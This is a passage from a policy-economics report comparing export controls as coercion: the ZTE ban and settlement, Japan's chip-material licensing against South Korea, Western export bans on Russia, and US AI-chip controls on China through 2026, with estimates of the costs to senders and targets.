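- ZTE paid a further penalty of $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow at an American bank.
- It replaced the whole board and the senior leadership of both companies named in the order.
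- For ten years it has to employ a compliance team that BIS selects and that answers to BIS. In August the department chose Roscoe Howard to coordinate this work.
- A new denial order hangs over the company for the same ten years, and BIS can activate it after any further violation.

Reuters' *China's ZTE posts 1.1 billion first-half loss* (2018) put ZTE's net loss for the first half of 2018 at 7.8 billion yuan, after a profit of 2.3 billion a year earlier. Revenue fell 27 percent, or about 14.6 billion yuan ($2.1 billion). Converge Digest's *ZTE counts its losses for 1H18* attributes the loss mainly to the $1 billion penalty (roughly 6.5 billion yuan). The shutdown and everything else therefore account for about 3.6 billion yuan of the change in profit, or a little over $500 million. The shutdown cost no more than this because ZTE settled quickly. The company settled to avoid the loss it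 expected if the ban continued, which by its own account was the whole firm.

### Who won the ZTE dispute

Americans disagreed about this at the time. Ross told CNBC that the settlement should be a strong deterrent, since the ban had more or less put ZTE out of business, and that the government still had "the power to shut them down again". Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, drew the opposite lesson from Trump's reversal, telling the Los Angeles Times that he did not believe the president was willing to bear any cost to confront China.

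They were talking about different targets. ZTE had just been through one ban, so it had good reason to take the threat of a second seriously. The Chinese government had learned that it could get such a ban eased by linking it to something the president wanted more.

The April order had given ZTE no way to end the ban. It was to run for seven years, and BIS justified it by saying that ZTE was unable or unwilling to be a reliable recipient of American goods. That is closer to denial than to coercion. It became coercion when the president asked for a settlement, because ZTE could then end the ban by accepting terms. Trump eased the ban under pressure from Beijing, but easing it also allowed the United States to get something in return. It is impossible to know whether he could have got more by waiting, but ZTE had stopped operating and might not have lasted much longer.

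### Japan's licensing of three chip materials

Japan's dispute with South Korea began in the courts. In 2018 the South Korean Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War, when Japan ruled Korea. The Japanese government held that a treaty of 1965 had settled all such claims. On 1 July 2019 it announced stricter export controls on three materials bound for South Korea:

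- hydrogen fluoride, which cleans silicon wafers and etches away unwanted material
- photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid for printing circuit patterns on them
- fluorinated polyimide, a plastic that goes into displays.

Until 4 July, exporters could use bulk licences, which cover repeated shipments and normally last three years. From then on they needed an individual licence for each export, as Baker McKenzie's *International Trade & Commerce* (2019) explains, and had to apply to the head office of Japan's trade ministry, METI, instead of a regional one. Approval could take 90 days or more, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Japan Short-Circuits the Tech Exports That Made South Korea Rich*.

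Japan never openly tied the controls to the court rulings. METI cited damaged "relations of trust" with South Korea and unspecified improper handling of the materials there. In a reply to Korean accusations of retaliation, which Embassy News printed, Japan said that exporters could go on selling freely if there was no concern that the goods would end up in weapons. Few outside observers accepted this explanation. Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, treats the controls as an attempt to settle the historical dispute in Japan's favour. *Securitizing high-technology industries* describes them as a display of Japan's influence over South Korean industry.

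The trade was tiny compared with what depended on it. South Korea bought about $509 million worth of the three materials from Japan in 2018, according to import figures in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024). That figure covers customs categories somewhat broader than the controlled items. Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports. One market analyst quoted by ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, thought the dispute could cut South Korean output by as much as 2.6 percent in 2020.

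### What happened to Korean imports

Kim used Korean customs data to compare imports from Japan before and after the announcement. In the table, 100 is the monthly average from January 2018 to June 2019.

| Material | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | Monthly average, July 2019 to December 2020 | Japan's share of Korean imports before | Japan's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist (share leaves out Belgium) | 192 | 110 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
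| Fluorinated polyimide | 109 | 83 | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 12 | 42.8% | 10.9% |

Korean firms hoarded photoresist. Imports from Japan nearly doubled in July, dropped sharply two months later and stayed low for six months, then returned to normal after a year. Samsung also bought six to ten months' supply from a firm in Belgium that belonged to JSR, a Japanese chemical company. Japan's exports of photoresist to Belgium rose at the same time, so South Korea was still buying Japanese photoresist, some of it through Belgium.

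Imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan, by contrast, collapsed in the first month and stayed low. China and Taiwan gained most of the share Japan lost, although imports from China also fell by about 35 percent in value. The table's figures imply that South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride roughly halved, and Korean producers filled part of the gap.

Kim explains the contrast with a model in which a firm decides where to buy each material and how much to store. Japan's controls created a risk of refusal, which gave the firm a reason to stock up while supplies still arrived. They also made every Japanese shipment slower and more troublesome, which gave it a reason to buy elsewhere.

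Whether a firm hoards a material or orders more of it from other countries depends mainly on how much it was already buying from Japan. A chipmaker that gets 94 percent of its photoresist from Japan has few other suppliers, so it hoards, while one that already buys more than half of its hydrogen fluoride from other countries can order more from them. The model reproduced the pattern for all three materials even when Kim assumed that they were equally easy to replace and faced the same extra red tape.

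The model's weak point is its estimate of the risk of refusal, because nobody knows how likely Korean firms thought a refusal was. Kim inferred the risk from the number of news articles about the dispute and adjusted the estimate until the model's results fitted six features of the import data.

Kim's claim that Japan never enforced any actual restriction needs some qualification, because METI's chronology dates the first individual licence to 8 August, five weeks after the rule took effect. Photoresist that arrived in July must therefore have left Japan before the rule applied or been of a kind it did not cover. Hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan may have collapsed in the first month more because licences were missing than because Korean firms chose other suppliers. But those imports stayed low for the next 17 months, when licences were available, which suggests that many buyers had switched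 suppliers.

### What the controls cost each side

South Korea's chip industry suffered little visible harm. A year after the announcement, The Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* found no major damage. But Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea imported less chipmaking equipment, which factories use together with these materials, and exported more of it to China. They suggest that some firms may have been moving production there. If so, the controls did harm that would not show up in a count of halted factories, but the evidence for this is indirect.

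The South Korean government pledged 7.8 trillion won (about €5.7 billion) to support domestic production of key manufacturing materials, according to the logistics company DHL. This was more than ten times what South Korea had been paying Japan each year for the three materials, although the money was also meant for many others. Korean firms able to make the controlled materials responded mostly by adding factory capacity, and sold more as a result, but they did not increase their research spending. South Korea's trade deficit with Japan fell in 2019 to its lowest in 16 years, which The Asia Business Daily credits to growing self-sufficiency. The drop in equipment purchases would also have reduced the deficit, so the smaller deficit is weak evidence that the pledge was working.

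Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls cut Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8 percent, with no comparable fall in the other two materials. South Korea bought about $73 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018, so the suppliers would lose about $70 million a year in sales if they found no other customers. Some apparently found other customers. In an earlier version of the study, Makioka and Zhang (2023) found that Japanese production did not fall and that exports shifted towards the United States.

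The lasting harm to Japan probably came from giving its best customers a reason to find other suppliers. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019) raised this risk within months of the announcement in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, a staff paper of the US International Trade Commission. Customers did switch suppliers for hydrogen fluoride but not for photoresist, at least up to the end of 2020.

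### The diplomatic dispute and its end

The quarrel spread beyond chips. In August 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its "white list" of 27 countries with simpler export procedures, and South Korea announced that it would do the same to Japan. Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese beer, cars and clothing. Later that month South Korea decided to end a military intelligence agreement with Japan that mattered a great deal to the United States. In September it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In November South Korea suspended its decision to end the intelligence agreement, just before the agreement was due to expire. Japan eased the controls on photoresist in December but kept the other two in place.

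The export controls stayed in place until March 2023. On 6 March a new South Korean government announced that a Korean foundation, using money from Korean companies, would compensate the wartime labourers. The Japanese firms would therefore not have to pay, which was most of what Tokyo had wanted. Ten days later, METI reported in *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) that it had reviewed South Korea's own export controls and found them improved. South Korea agreed to withdraw its WTO complaint, and Japan restored bulk licences for all three materials. This came 44 months after the controls began, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023). Japan put South Korea back on the white list that summer.

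The controls may have contributed only by giving Japan something to offer in return for South Korea's concession. Relief followed the concession within days, as it would if coercion had succeeded, but by 2023 Korean industry had long since adjusted, so lifting the controls was worth little to it. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who took office in 2022, wanted closer relations with Japan for other reasons, including the threat from North Korea. As with Israel in 1992, the government that made the concession was not the one the sender had put under pressure.

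### Why ZTE gave in and South Korea did not

The simplest explanation is that ZTE ran out of parts, while South Korea never ran out of materials. The American ban covered everything ZTE bought from the United States, including some parts that no other country supplied. Japan had a comparable hold over South Korea in photoresist but never used it fully, announcing that it might refuse to sell and then continuing to sell. Korean firms took the danger seriously enough to stockpile, which made a later refusal less frightening. Morgan and Kobayashi's argument about adjustment also fits both cases. ZTE's losses would have continued as long as the ban did, so it could end them by settling. Korean firms bore much of their cost in finding new suppliers, and no concession by their government would have recovered that money.

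The demands were also different. ZTE had to pay, replace its leadership and admit inspectors, all of which a company can do. Japan's real grievance was a ruling that the South Korean government could not simply overturn. The ruling concerned colonial rule, and giving way to foreign pressure on that subject would have been very unpopular. Because Tokyo denied that its controls had anything to do with the ruling, it could not say openly what would end them. It could ask only for better export controls in South Korea. Seoul was able to provide these, which eventually gave both governments a respectable way to end the dispute over Japan's controls.

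Drezner's model gives another reason why South Korea held out and ZTE gave in. South Korea could expect the argument over wartime labour to return, so giving way in 2019 would have invited further demands. ZTE also had to worry about its reputation, but it was on the verge of collapse and couldn't put its reputation ahead of survival.

The ZTE and South Korean cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The comparison among the three Korean materials is more reliable because each involved the same governments and the same dispute. It shows that access to other suppliers shaped how firms responded, but not whether a complete cut-off of photoresist would have changed the South Korean government's mind, because Japan never imposed one.

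Neither case shows what a narrow measure can do to a major power. ZTE was a Chinese company, but the United States was not asking the Chinese government to change any policy. Beijing used its leverage in the trade talks to help ZTE. Four weeks after the order, the president promised to help the company, although the ban stayed in force until July, after ZTE had settled and paid. South Korea is a state, but a much smaller one than China, and it faced slow licensing rather than a lasting refusal. Washington's later controls on AI chips would restrict a whole Chinese industry, and the Chinese government can spend far more on replacements than South Korea could.

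## Export bans on Russia and the choice of products

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners stopped selling it thousands of products. Economists have measured the effects on both sides more closely than they have for ZTE or South Korea. *On the design of effective sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, 2024) compares the two sides' losses in the most detail.

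According to an earlier draft, Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim (2023), export bans looked attractive because the EU supplied about 40 percent of Russia's imports before the war, while Russia took less than 2 percent of the EU's exports. The two sides depended on each other much more equally in energy, because the EU bought 25 percent of its imported oil and 40 percent of its imported gas from Russia.

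The order in which Western governments acted reflects this difference. They began to ban exports to Russia almost at once. As Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Trade Sanctions*, they did not restrict what Russia sold until towards the end of 2022, when the EU and the G7 countries stopped buying seaborne Russian oil and introduced the price cap. Western governments also imposed financial sanctions early, freezing more than $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cutting key Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments.

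The export bans centred on technology such as semiconductors, aircraft parts and oil-refining equipment, but soon covered many other products. By October 2022 the EU, the United States or both had restricted exports in about 44 percent of all product categories. The restricted categories made up about 20 percent of Russia's imports. By July 2024 the bans of 35 countries covered 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The bans were narrow compared with an embargo, but much wider than a ban on a few chokepoints.

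### How to rank 5,000 products

Customs authorities sort goods into about 5,000 standard categories. For each category, Hausmann and colleagues estimated how much the Russian economy would lose if a whole coalition stopped selling it. Their coalition consists of the EU, the United States, the other G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan. The estimate depends on four quantities:

- λ, Russia's spending on the product as a share of its output
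- Ω, the coalition's share of that spending
- σ, how easily Russian buyers can replace one country's version of the product with another's
- θ, how easily the firms that use the product can switch to a different one.

The formula is

Loss ≈ λ × [L + (1 − θ) × L²], where L = −ln(1 − Ω) ÷ (σ − 1)

L is the logarithm of the factor by which the ban raises the product's price in Russia. The L² term accounts for buyers who cannot do without the product and so spend a larger share of their money on it as its price rises. For consumer goods θ is 1, so the term disappears. For inputs to other industries θ is set at 0.2.

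Take an invented industrial input on which Russian firms spend $1 billion a year, with σ at 5.

| | Coalition has 50% of the market | Coalition has 90% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the coalition gives up | $500 million | $900 million |
| L | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Rise in the Russian price | 19% | 78% |
| Loss to the Russian economy | about $200 million | about $840 million |
| Russian loss per dollar of sales given up | $0.39 | $0.93 |

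The coalition's share is 1.8 times as large in the last column, but the damage is about four times as large. (An appendix to the draft halves the L² term, which lowers the larger loss to about $710 million, still nearly four times the smaller one.) When the coalition's share is 50 percent, Russian buyers can turn to suppliers who already provide half of what they use. At 90 percent, the remaining suppliers provide only a tenth, and their versions are imperfect replacements for the rest. At 99 percent, the price would more than triple.

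By the same arithmetic, if countries with 40 of those 90 percentage points keep selling, Russia avoids about three quarters of the damage. This is why disputes with allies over joining a ban matter so much.

The ranking includes some unexpected targets. Russia imported only $354 million worth of scent and flavour mixtures for food and drink, but they rank ninth because the coalition had 79 percent of the market and buyers would struggle to replace them. Neither the EU nor the United States had restricted them. Large aircraft rank tenth, although Russia imported $2.7 billion worth. In the model, the coalition has only 16 percent of that market, and buyers can easily switch between aircraft from different countries.

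That is hard to believe of a country whose airlines relied on Airbus and Boeing. Russian home production had to be estimated from broad industry figures. Some of the values for σ come from small changes in trade costs, and the paper acknowledges that these may exaggerate Russia's ability to cope with a complete ban. The ranking is useful for finding candidates, but anyone using it would need to check them against knowledge of the industry.

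The EU and the United States mostly restricted products that Russia imported in large amounts. After adjusting for import size, the paper found no systematic relation between the actual bans and its ranking. More than half of the restricted categories were on only one of the two lists, so Russian buyers could often switch between European and American suppliers.

### The estimated losses

The formula covers one product at a time and ignores losses to the coalition. To estimate both sides' losses, the draft groups the bans into 15 industries and uses a larger model of world trade, in which industries buy from one another across borders. The draft compares six sets of bans.

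| Bans on exports to Russia | Russia's loss |
|---|---|
| EU and US bans as they stood in October 2022 | 0.5% |
| The whole coalition adopts the EU list | 0.9% |
| The whole coalition adopts the US list | 0.8% |
| EU and US bans stay, and the whole coalition adds top-ranked products until it bans as much trade as under the EU list | 0.7% |
| The whole coalition bans only top-ranked products, covering the same amount of trade | 1.2% |
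| As in the previous row, with 50 percent more trade | 1.7% |

The coalition loses about 0.01 percent in every case. The published version likewise puts Russia's loss at typically about 100 times that of the sanctioning countries. It also estimates that better coordination and a better choice of products would increase the damage to Russia by about 80 percent, with little or no extra loss to the sanctioning countries. The draft put this increase at about 60 percent, based on comparing the fourth and fifth rows. The choice of products alone increases the damage by about 30 percent, the difference between the second and fifth rows.

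The factor of 100 compares losses as percentages of each side's economy. In dollars, Russia's loss was only about two to five times the coalition's, because the coalition's combined economy is much larger. The percentages are a good guide to whether the senders could afford the bans, and the senders clearly could. Even the Baltic states, which trade most with Russia, would lose only about a tenth as much as Russia in percentage terms.

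As in the invented example, though, a high ratio can go with a small loss to the target. The coalition would have to ban about 45 percent of its exports to Russia, chosen for maximum effect, to cause a loss of 1.2 percent, which is a mild recession at most. The ratio was so high mainly because the coalition sold so little to Russia, so it would not be the same for a larger trading partner.

### What the model leaves out

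The model leaves out retaliation, although it was a central worry in 2022. Miguel Almunia, who discussed the paper at a conference, suggested comparing the cost of retaliation with the estimated losses. In *On the Design of Effective Sanctions*, Almunia (2023) cites an estimate that losing Russian oil and gas would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of its output. Even the low figure is about fifty times the coalition's average loss from the export bans. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe during 2022, but it was also facing financial sanctions and Western arms deliveries to Ukraine, so nobody can say how much of that cost the export bans caused.

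The model also leaves out stocks of machinery. The EU's bans fell heavily on capital goods, equipment that lasts for years, and Russian factories could keep using what they had. The draft includes a simple correction. If a year's purchases provide a tenth of the services a factory gets from its machines, a ban that raised the price of new machines by 78 percent would raise the cost of those services by only about 6 percent in the short run. The damage would grow as the machines wore out, and would grow sooner if the factory could not get proper spare parts.

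The model also leaves out bottlenecks, which is a more serious omission for anyone interested in chokepoints. In the formula, a ban only raises a product's price, so buyers who pay enough can still get it. ZTE could not buy its American parts at any price, so it stopped operating. If the coalition's share is 100 percent, the formula gives an infinite price and so does not apply. The paper acknowledges that a missing part can stop production far down a supply chain and that its estimates do not capture this. The model therefore probably understates the effect of withholding something nobody else makes.

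It probably overstates the effect of bans on goods that are easy to smuggle, because it assumes perfect enforcement.

### What happened to Russian imports and firms

Egorov and colleagues measured enforcement with Russian customs records. They compiled the bans of 35 countries by hand, about 72,000 combinations of product and exporting country, and matched them with shipments up to the end of 2023. They then compared the change in banned trade with the change in trade that remained legal. The war, the bank sanctions and the disruption of shipping affected both groups, so the difference between the two changes is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the export bans alone. The two groups moved in parallel before the invasion, which supports the comparison.

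Imports of banned products from the countries that banned them fell by 55 percent relative to legal trade, and the drop had reached 72 percent by the end of 2023. Imports of the same products from countries on good terms with Russia, such as China and Turkey, more than doubled.

Russian customs forms record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. Nearly all of the increase consisted of goods made outside the country that shipped them. About two thirds of it came originally from the sanctioning countries. At least until the end of 2023, then, Russia was mostly getting the same Western goods through other countries, and Chinese or Turkish versions played a much smaller part.

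These detours made up for about half of the loss. Imports of banned products from all countries fell by 27 percent relative to other products. The fall was about 18 percent in a stricter test limited to the months around the first ban on each product.

Revenue at Russian firms that had imported the banned goods before the war fell by about 14 percent relative to firms that had not, and it had not recovered by the end of 2023. Among science and technology firms, the fall was close to 20 percent. The importers' customers and suppliers also lost sales. Industries that had relied more on banned imports shrank too, so rivals had not simply taken over the lost business.

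Firms with military contracts suffered about as much as other firms. Yet imports of the components that Ukrainian intelligence had identified in Russian weapons did not fall significantly, and their total value may have risen. Wartime demand for these parts was very high, so imports might have grown faster without the bans. Even so, the governments failed to cut off the goods they most wanted to withhold. Electronic parts are small, many distributors sell them, and the Russian state would pay a great deal to get them. A ban on a short list of such goods costs the sender little but is very hard to enforce.

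Data on this trade are less reliable after 2023 because complete Russian customs records are no longer available. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) now relies on other countries' reports of their sales to Russia, which it warns almost certainly undercount the trade (KSE 2026). KSE's July report, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), found that Russia's dependence on China had deepened.

Astrov (2026), in *Why is Russia so resilient to sanctions?*, finds limited evidence of substantial economic harm from sanctions and attributes Russia's recent slowdown largely to other causes. He explains the country's resilience by military spending, loopholes, and the refusal of China and much of the global South to join in. His view can be reconciled with the customs study because Egorov and colleagues compared groups of firms and did not try to explain the economy's total growth. Only 2.5 percent of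 Russian firms had imported the banned goods directly, though these firms were probably larger than average. A national loss of around 1 percent, as in the Hausmann model, would also be easy to miss beside a large increase in war spending.

### Losses among the exporters

The Hausmann estimate of sender cost is an average over very large economies, and individual exporters can lose much more. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, Basker and Kamal (2026) of the US Census Bureau studied the US restrictions on exports to Russia imposed in 2014, after Russia's annexation of Crimea. The affected American firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia. They also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries, and reduced their average payroll.

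American grain farmers found other buyers after the 1980 embargo, but a maker of specialised equipment may find this harder because it designed the equipment for particular customers. It may also have used its Russian income to pay for development or sales staff that served its other markets. American chip suppliers have raised a similar worry about losing Chinese customers.

European exporters seem to have found it easier to redirect their sales after 2022. Sjöholm (2026), in *Chinese Export Gains, EU Export Losses, and Russian Import Reorientation after the 2022 Sanctions*, found signs that they sold more of the same products to other countries, excluding those on transit routes to Russia. The two findings can both be true because one is about firms and the other is about products. If one firm shrinks and a competitor takes its foreign customers, the country's exports may hardly change.

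The firms that lose from export bans will still complain to their governments, and there may be few enough of them to organise. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) finds that the direct cost to French exporters was limited overall but fell heavily on a few sectors and firms. The number of firms that could lose in this way has grown in the United States, where Basker and Kamal found that the share of exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

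Retaliation also hurts companies whose products the sanctions don't restrict. Russia responded to the 2014 sanctions by banning Western food. Basker and Kamal (2025) found in *Food Fight* that American firms that had been selling the banned foods to Russia became 30 percentage points less likely than comparable firms to do so.

### Russia's decision to keep fighting

Russia was still fighting in 2026, so the sanctions have failed to make it stop. Western governments had also threatened severe sanctions before the invasion, and the threat did not deter Russia. Russia may not have fully believed the threat, since it had left much of its reserves where Western governments could freeze them.

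Governments imposed the export bans, financial sanctions and oil measures together, so the course of the war does not show what each contributed. All of them together did not end the war, so the export bans alone almost certainly would not have either. Taxes on energy exports provided 45 percent of Russia's federal budget before the war, so oil and gas were a much larger source of pressure than most of the goods on the export lists.

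The bans may have harmed Russia even though they failed. A government that accepts heavy casualties for its war aims is unlikely to abandon them over 1 or 2 percent of output. In the terms used earlier, B was far larger than C_T, so a more credible threat would not have helped. The same loss might have been enough to make the government give up a less important aim.

The bans were also meant to deny Russia resources, not just to coerce it. The EU said it wanted to deprive Russia of critical technologies and reduce its ability to wage war. By that standard the bans partly succeeded, since they reduced imports and weakened firms that supplied the military, but Russia kept getting the parts it needed most. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, judges that the sanctions as a whole limited Russia's financial and technological resources for the war, but that Ukraine's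 defence still depends on outside money and equipment.

The sanctions of 2014 may have done better as coercion. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) think the sanctions probably contributed to Russia's decision not to advance further into Ukraine that year, although they did not make Russia give up anything it had taken. In their account, Russia wanted to avoid additional financial sanctions, for which it was not yet prepared. Nobody can be sure what Russia would otherwise have done. If they are right, the threat of further financial sanctions held Russia back, and such sanctions are much broader than a ban on selected technology.

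## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, the year it joined the export bans on Russia, the United States also banned sales of its best AI chips to China. The Biden administration attached no demand to the chip rules, which were meant to deny China the chips. A few weeks before the main rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. President Trump later treated the same restrictions as something he could bargain with. By late 2026 the United States was ready to license a chip it had once banned, and China was keeping large numbers of those chips out.

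### From a ban to a licence

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its two best chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. On 7 October BIS issued a general rule with two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

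The rule applied only to chips that reached its thresholds for both processing power and connection speed. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections without changing the processors, and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800 to China for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of processing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not get the same result from many small chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just under the new limits but had faster memory than the H100. Fast memory helps more with running a finished model than with training one, so the 2023 rule mostly restricted training.

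| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Banned since 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Banned since 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Legal until autumn 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Legal until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Banned at first, by licence since January 2026 |

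As with the first rule, the United States made no demands of Beijing when it revised the controls in 2023. Even without a threat, Chinese buyers saw that more restrictions were likely and bought chips early. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly out of fear of new controls.

In April 2025, in the week when American tariffs on China reached 145 percent, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers, and again made no demand of China. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a deal under which China would resume selling rare-earth magnets. The H20 restriction had become part of a bargain only after it was imposed.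 Washington agreed to license sales partly to relieve pressure on American factories, so the reversal was closer to a concession under Chinese coercion than to a success for American coercion.

In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip and were discouraging firms from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

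In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score. In January 2026, BIS began considering applications case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Nvidia could send China no more than half the volume it sold to American customers. The buyer had to rule out military use. The United States charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the country on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China. These conditions applied to Nvidia and its customers and did not require the Chinese government to change its policies. The United States still barred sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

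Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. But Beijing restricted the imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume.

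An American threat to withdraw these licences would now put little pressure on the Chinese government, which was blocking most of the chips itself. The threat might still worry Alibaba or ByteDance, which need more computing power than they can get. As with ZTE, a threat would affect the firms and the government differently because they have different things to lose.

### What the controls cost American firms

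Of the individual US controls, the H20 ban has the clearest cost figures. Nvidia had designed the chip for China and could not sell many elsewhere, so it took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, for unsold stock and orders already placed with suppliers. It also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next.

By late October 2026, China contributed little to Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about twice the figure of a year earlier. Licensed chip sales to China made up $2.4 billion of this, or 2 percent. In the fiscal year to January 2025, all sales to China had made up 13 percent of revenue. The company's forecast for the following quarter excludes all Chinese data centre revenue (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

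Nvidia's own estimate of the loss is far higher. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. But Nvidia could have earned that money only if its manufacturers had made more chips, and for most of this period they could not keep up with its orders. A chip sold to China would often have meant one fewer for an American customer. As with grain in 1980, other buyers were ready. The H20 was the exception because Nvidia had designed it to fit the export rules for China, and it had no ready buyers elsewhere.

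Few suppliers have as many customers waiting as Nvidia does. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of three restricted lists. The most important is the Entity List. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed firm with goods covered by US export rules, and BIS usually refuses it. The study therefore measures the effect of bans on particular customers and does not test the rules on AI chips.

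The researchers first looked at share prices. They took 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed a customer of one of 156 American suppliers. For each, they estimated how the supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market and compared this with how they actually moved, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after. The shares fell by 2.5 percent more than expected, mostly within a few days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which comes to about $130 billion across all 156.

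Over three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 7.1 percent compared with American firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to unlisted Chinese customers. Banks lent the affected suppliers less, charged them more and gave them less time to repay. The suppliers' investment did not clearly change.

Much of this damage went beyond what the rules required, because the suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers at a rate 50 to 75 percent higher than before and signed up far fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared resale to listed firms, or had realised that more listings might follow. The suppliers did not make up the loss by finding customers in other countries, at least within three years.

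The $130 billion is the total fall in the companies' market value across listings made over more than a decade, not an annual cost. A loss of $857 million at 2.5 percent implies that the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so a few very large companies account for much of the total.

*Decoupling Risks*, from the think tank ITIF, models a policy that the United States has not adopted, a ban on American firms selling any chips to China. Chinese demand for chips was $151 billion in 2024, and American firms supplied about half of it. The paper estimates that they would lose $77 billion of revenue in the first year of a ban. If they kept spending the same share of revenue on research, that spending would fall by about $14 billion. In the paper's mildest case, a ban on sales to listed firms, they would lose $7.7 billion a year, but that figure follows from the model's assumption that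 such a ban would remove a tenth of their Chinese revenue.

The model does not allow for selling the chips to other buyers, so it overstates the loss for a company in Nvidia's position. But it also divides the lost sales among foreign competitors by existing market share, so Chinese chipmakers gain only $9 billion. Beijing would probably steer more of the business to its own firms, in which case the model understates how much the controls would strengthen a rival, which is the harm that is hardest to reverse.

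The table sets these sums against the estimates for a general break in trade. American output was about $29 trillion in 2024.

| Measure | American loss | Share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|
| H20 ban of April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge, once | 0.02% |
| Listings of Chinese customers, 2010 to 2022 | $130 billion of market value | 0.4% |
| No American chip sales to China (model) | $77 billion of revenue in the first year | 0.3% |
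| No American goods exports to China | $143 billion of sales a year | 0.5% |
| War over Taiwan (Bloomberg Economics) | About $2 trillion of output in the first year | 6.7% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because revenue, market value and output are different measures, but the existing chip controls clearly cost the United States a small fraction of what a break with China would. The gap between the chip model's figure and the figure for all goods exports looks surprisingly small, partly because the model covers everything American firms sell, including chips made in Taiwan, while the export figure covers only goods shipped from the United States.

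None of these sums includes the full cost of retaliation. In 2023 China barred chips from the American memory company Micron from its critical infrastructure, and according to ITIF, Micron plans to stop supplying server chips to China. China's restrictions on minerals were much more serious because they helped bring about the H20 reversal. The direct cost of the chip rules was low enough for two administrations to impose them without hesitation, but pressure from Beijing and months of lobbying by Nvidia weakened them.

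### What Chinese firms lost

The best evidence on individual Chinese companies also concerns listings. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses data from 2012 to 2024 to compare listed Chinese firms, before and after listing, with a large pool of unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries. Of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the Entity List, it covers the 149 for which the researchers found enough financial data.

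Listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 percent on average, its workforce by 33 percent and its total assets by 36 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, although only firms listed before 2020 had been on the list that long. The firms spent their cash but survived, and listing had no significant effect on their solvency, which measures how well a firm's own capital covers its debts.

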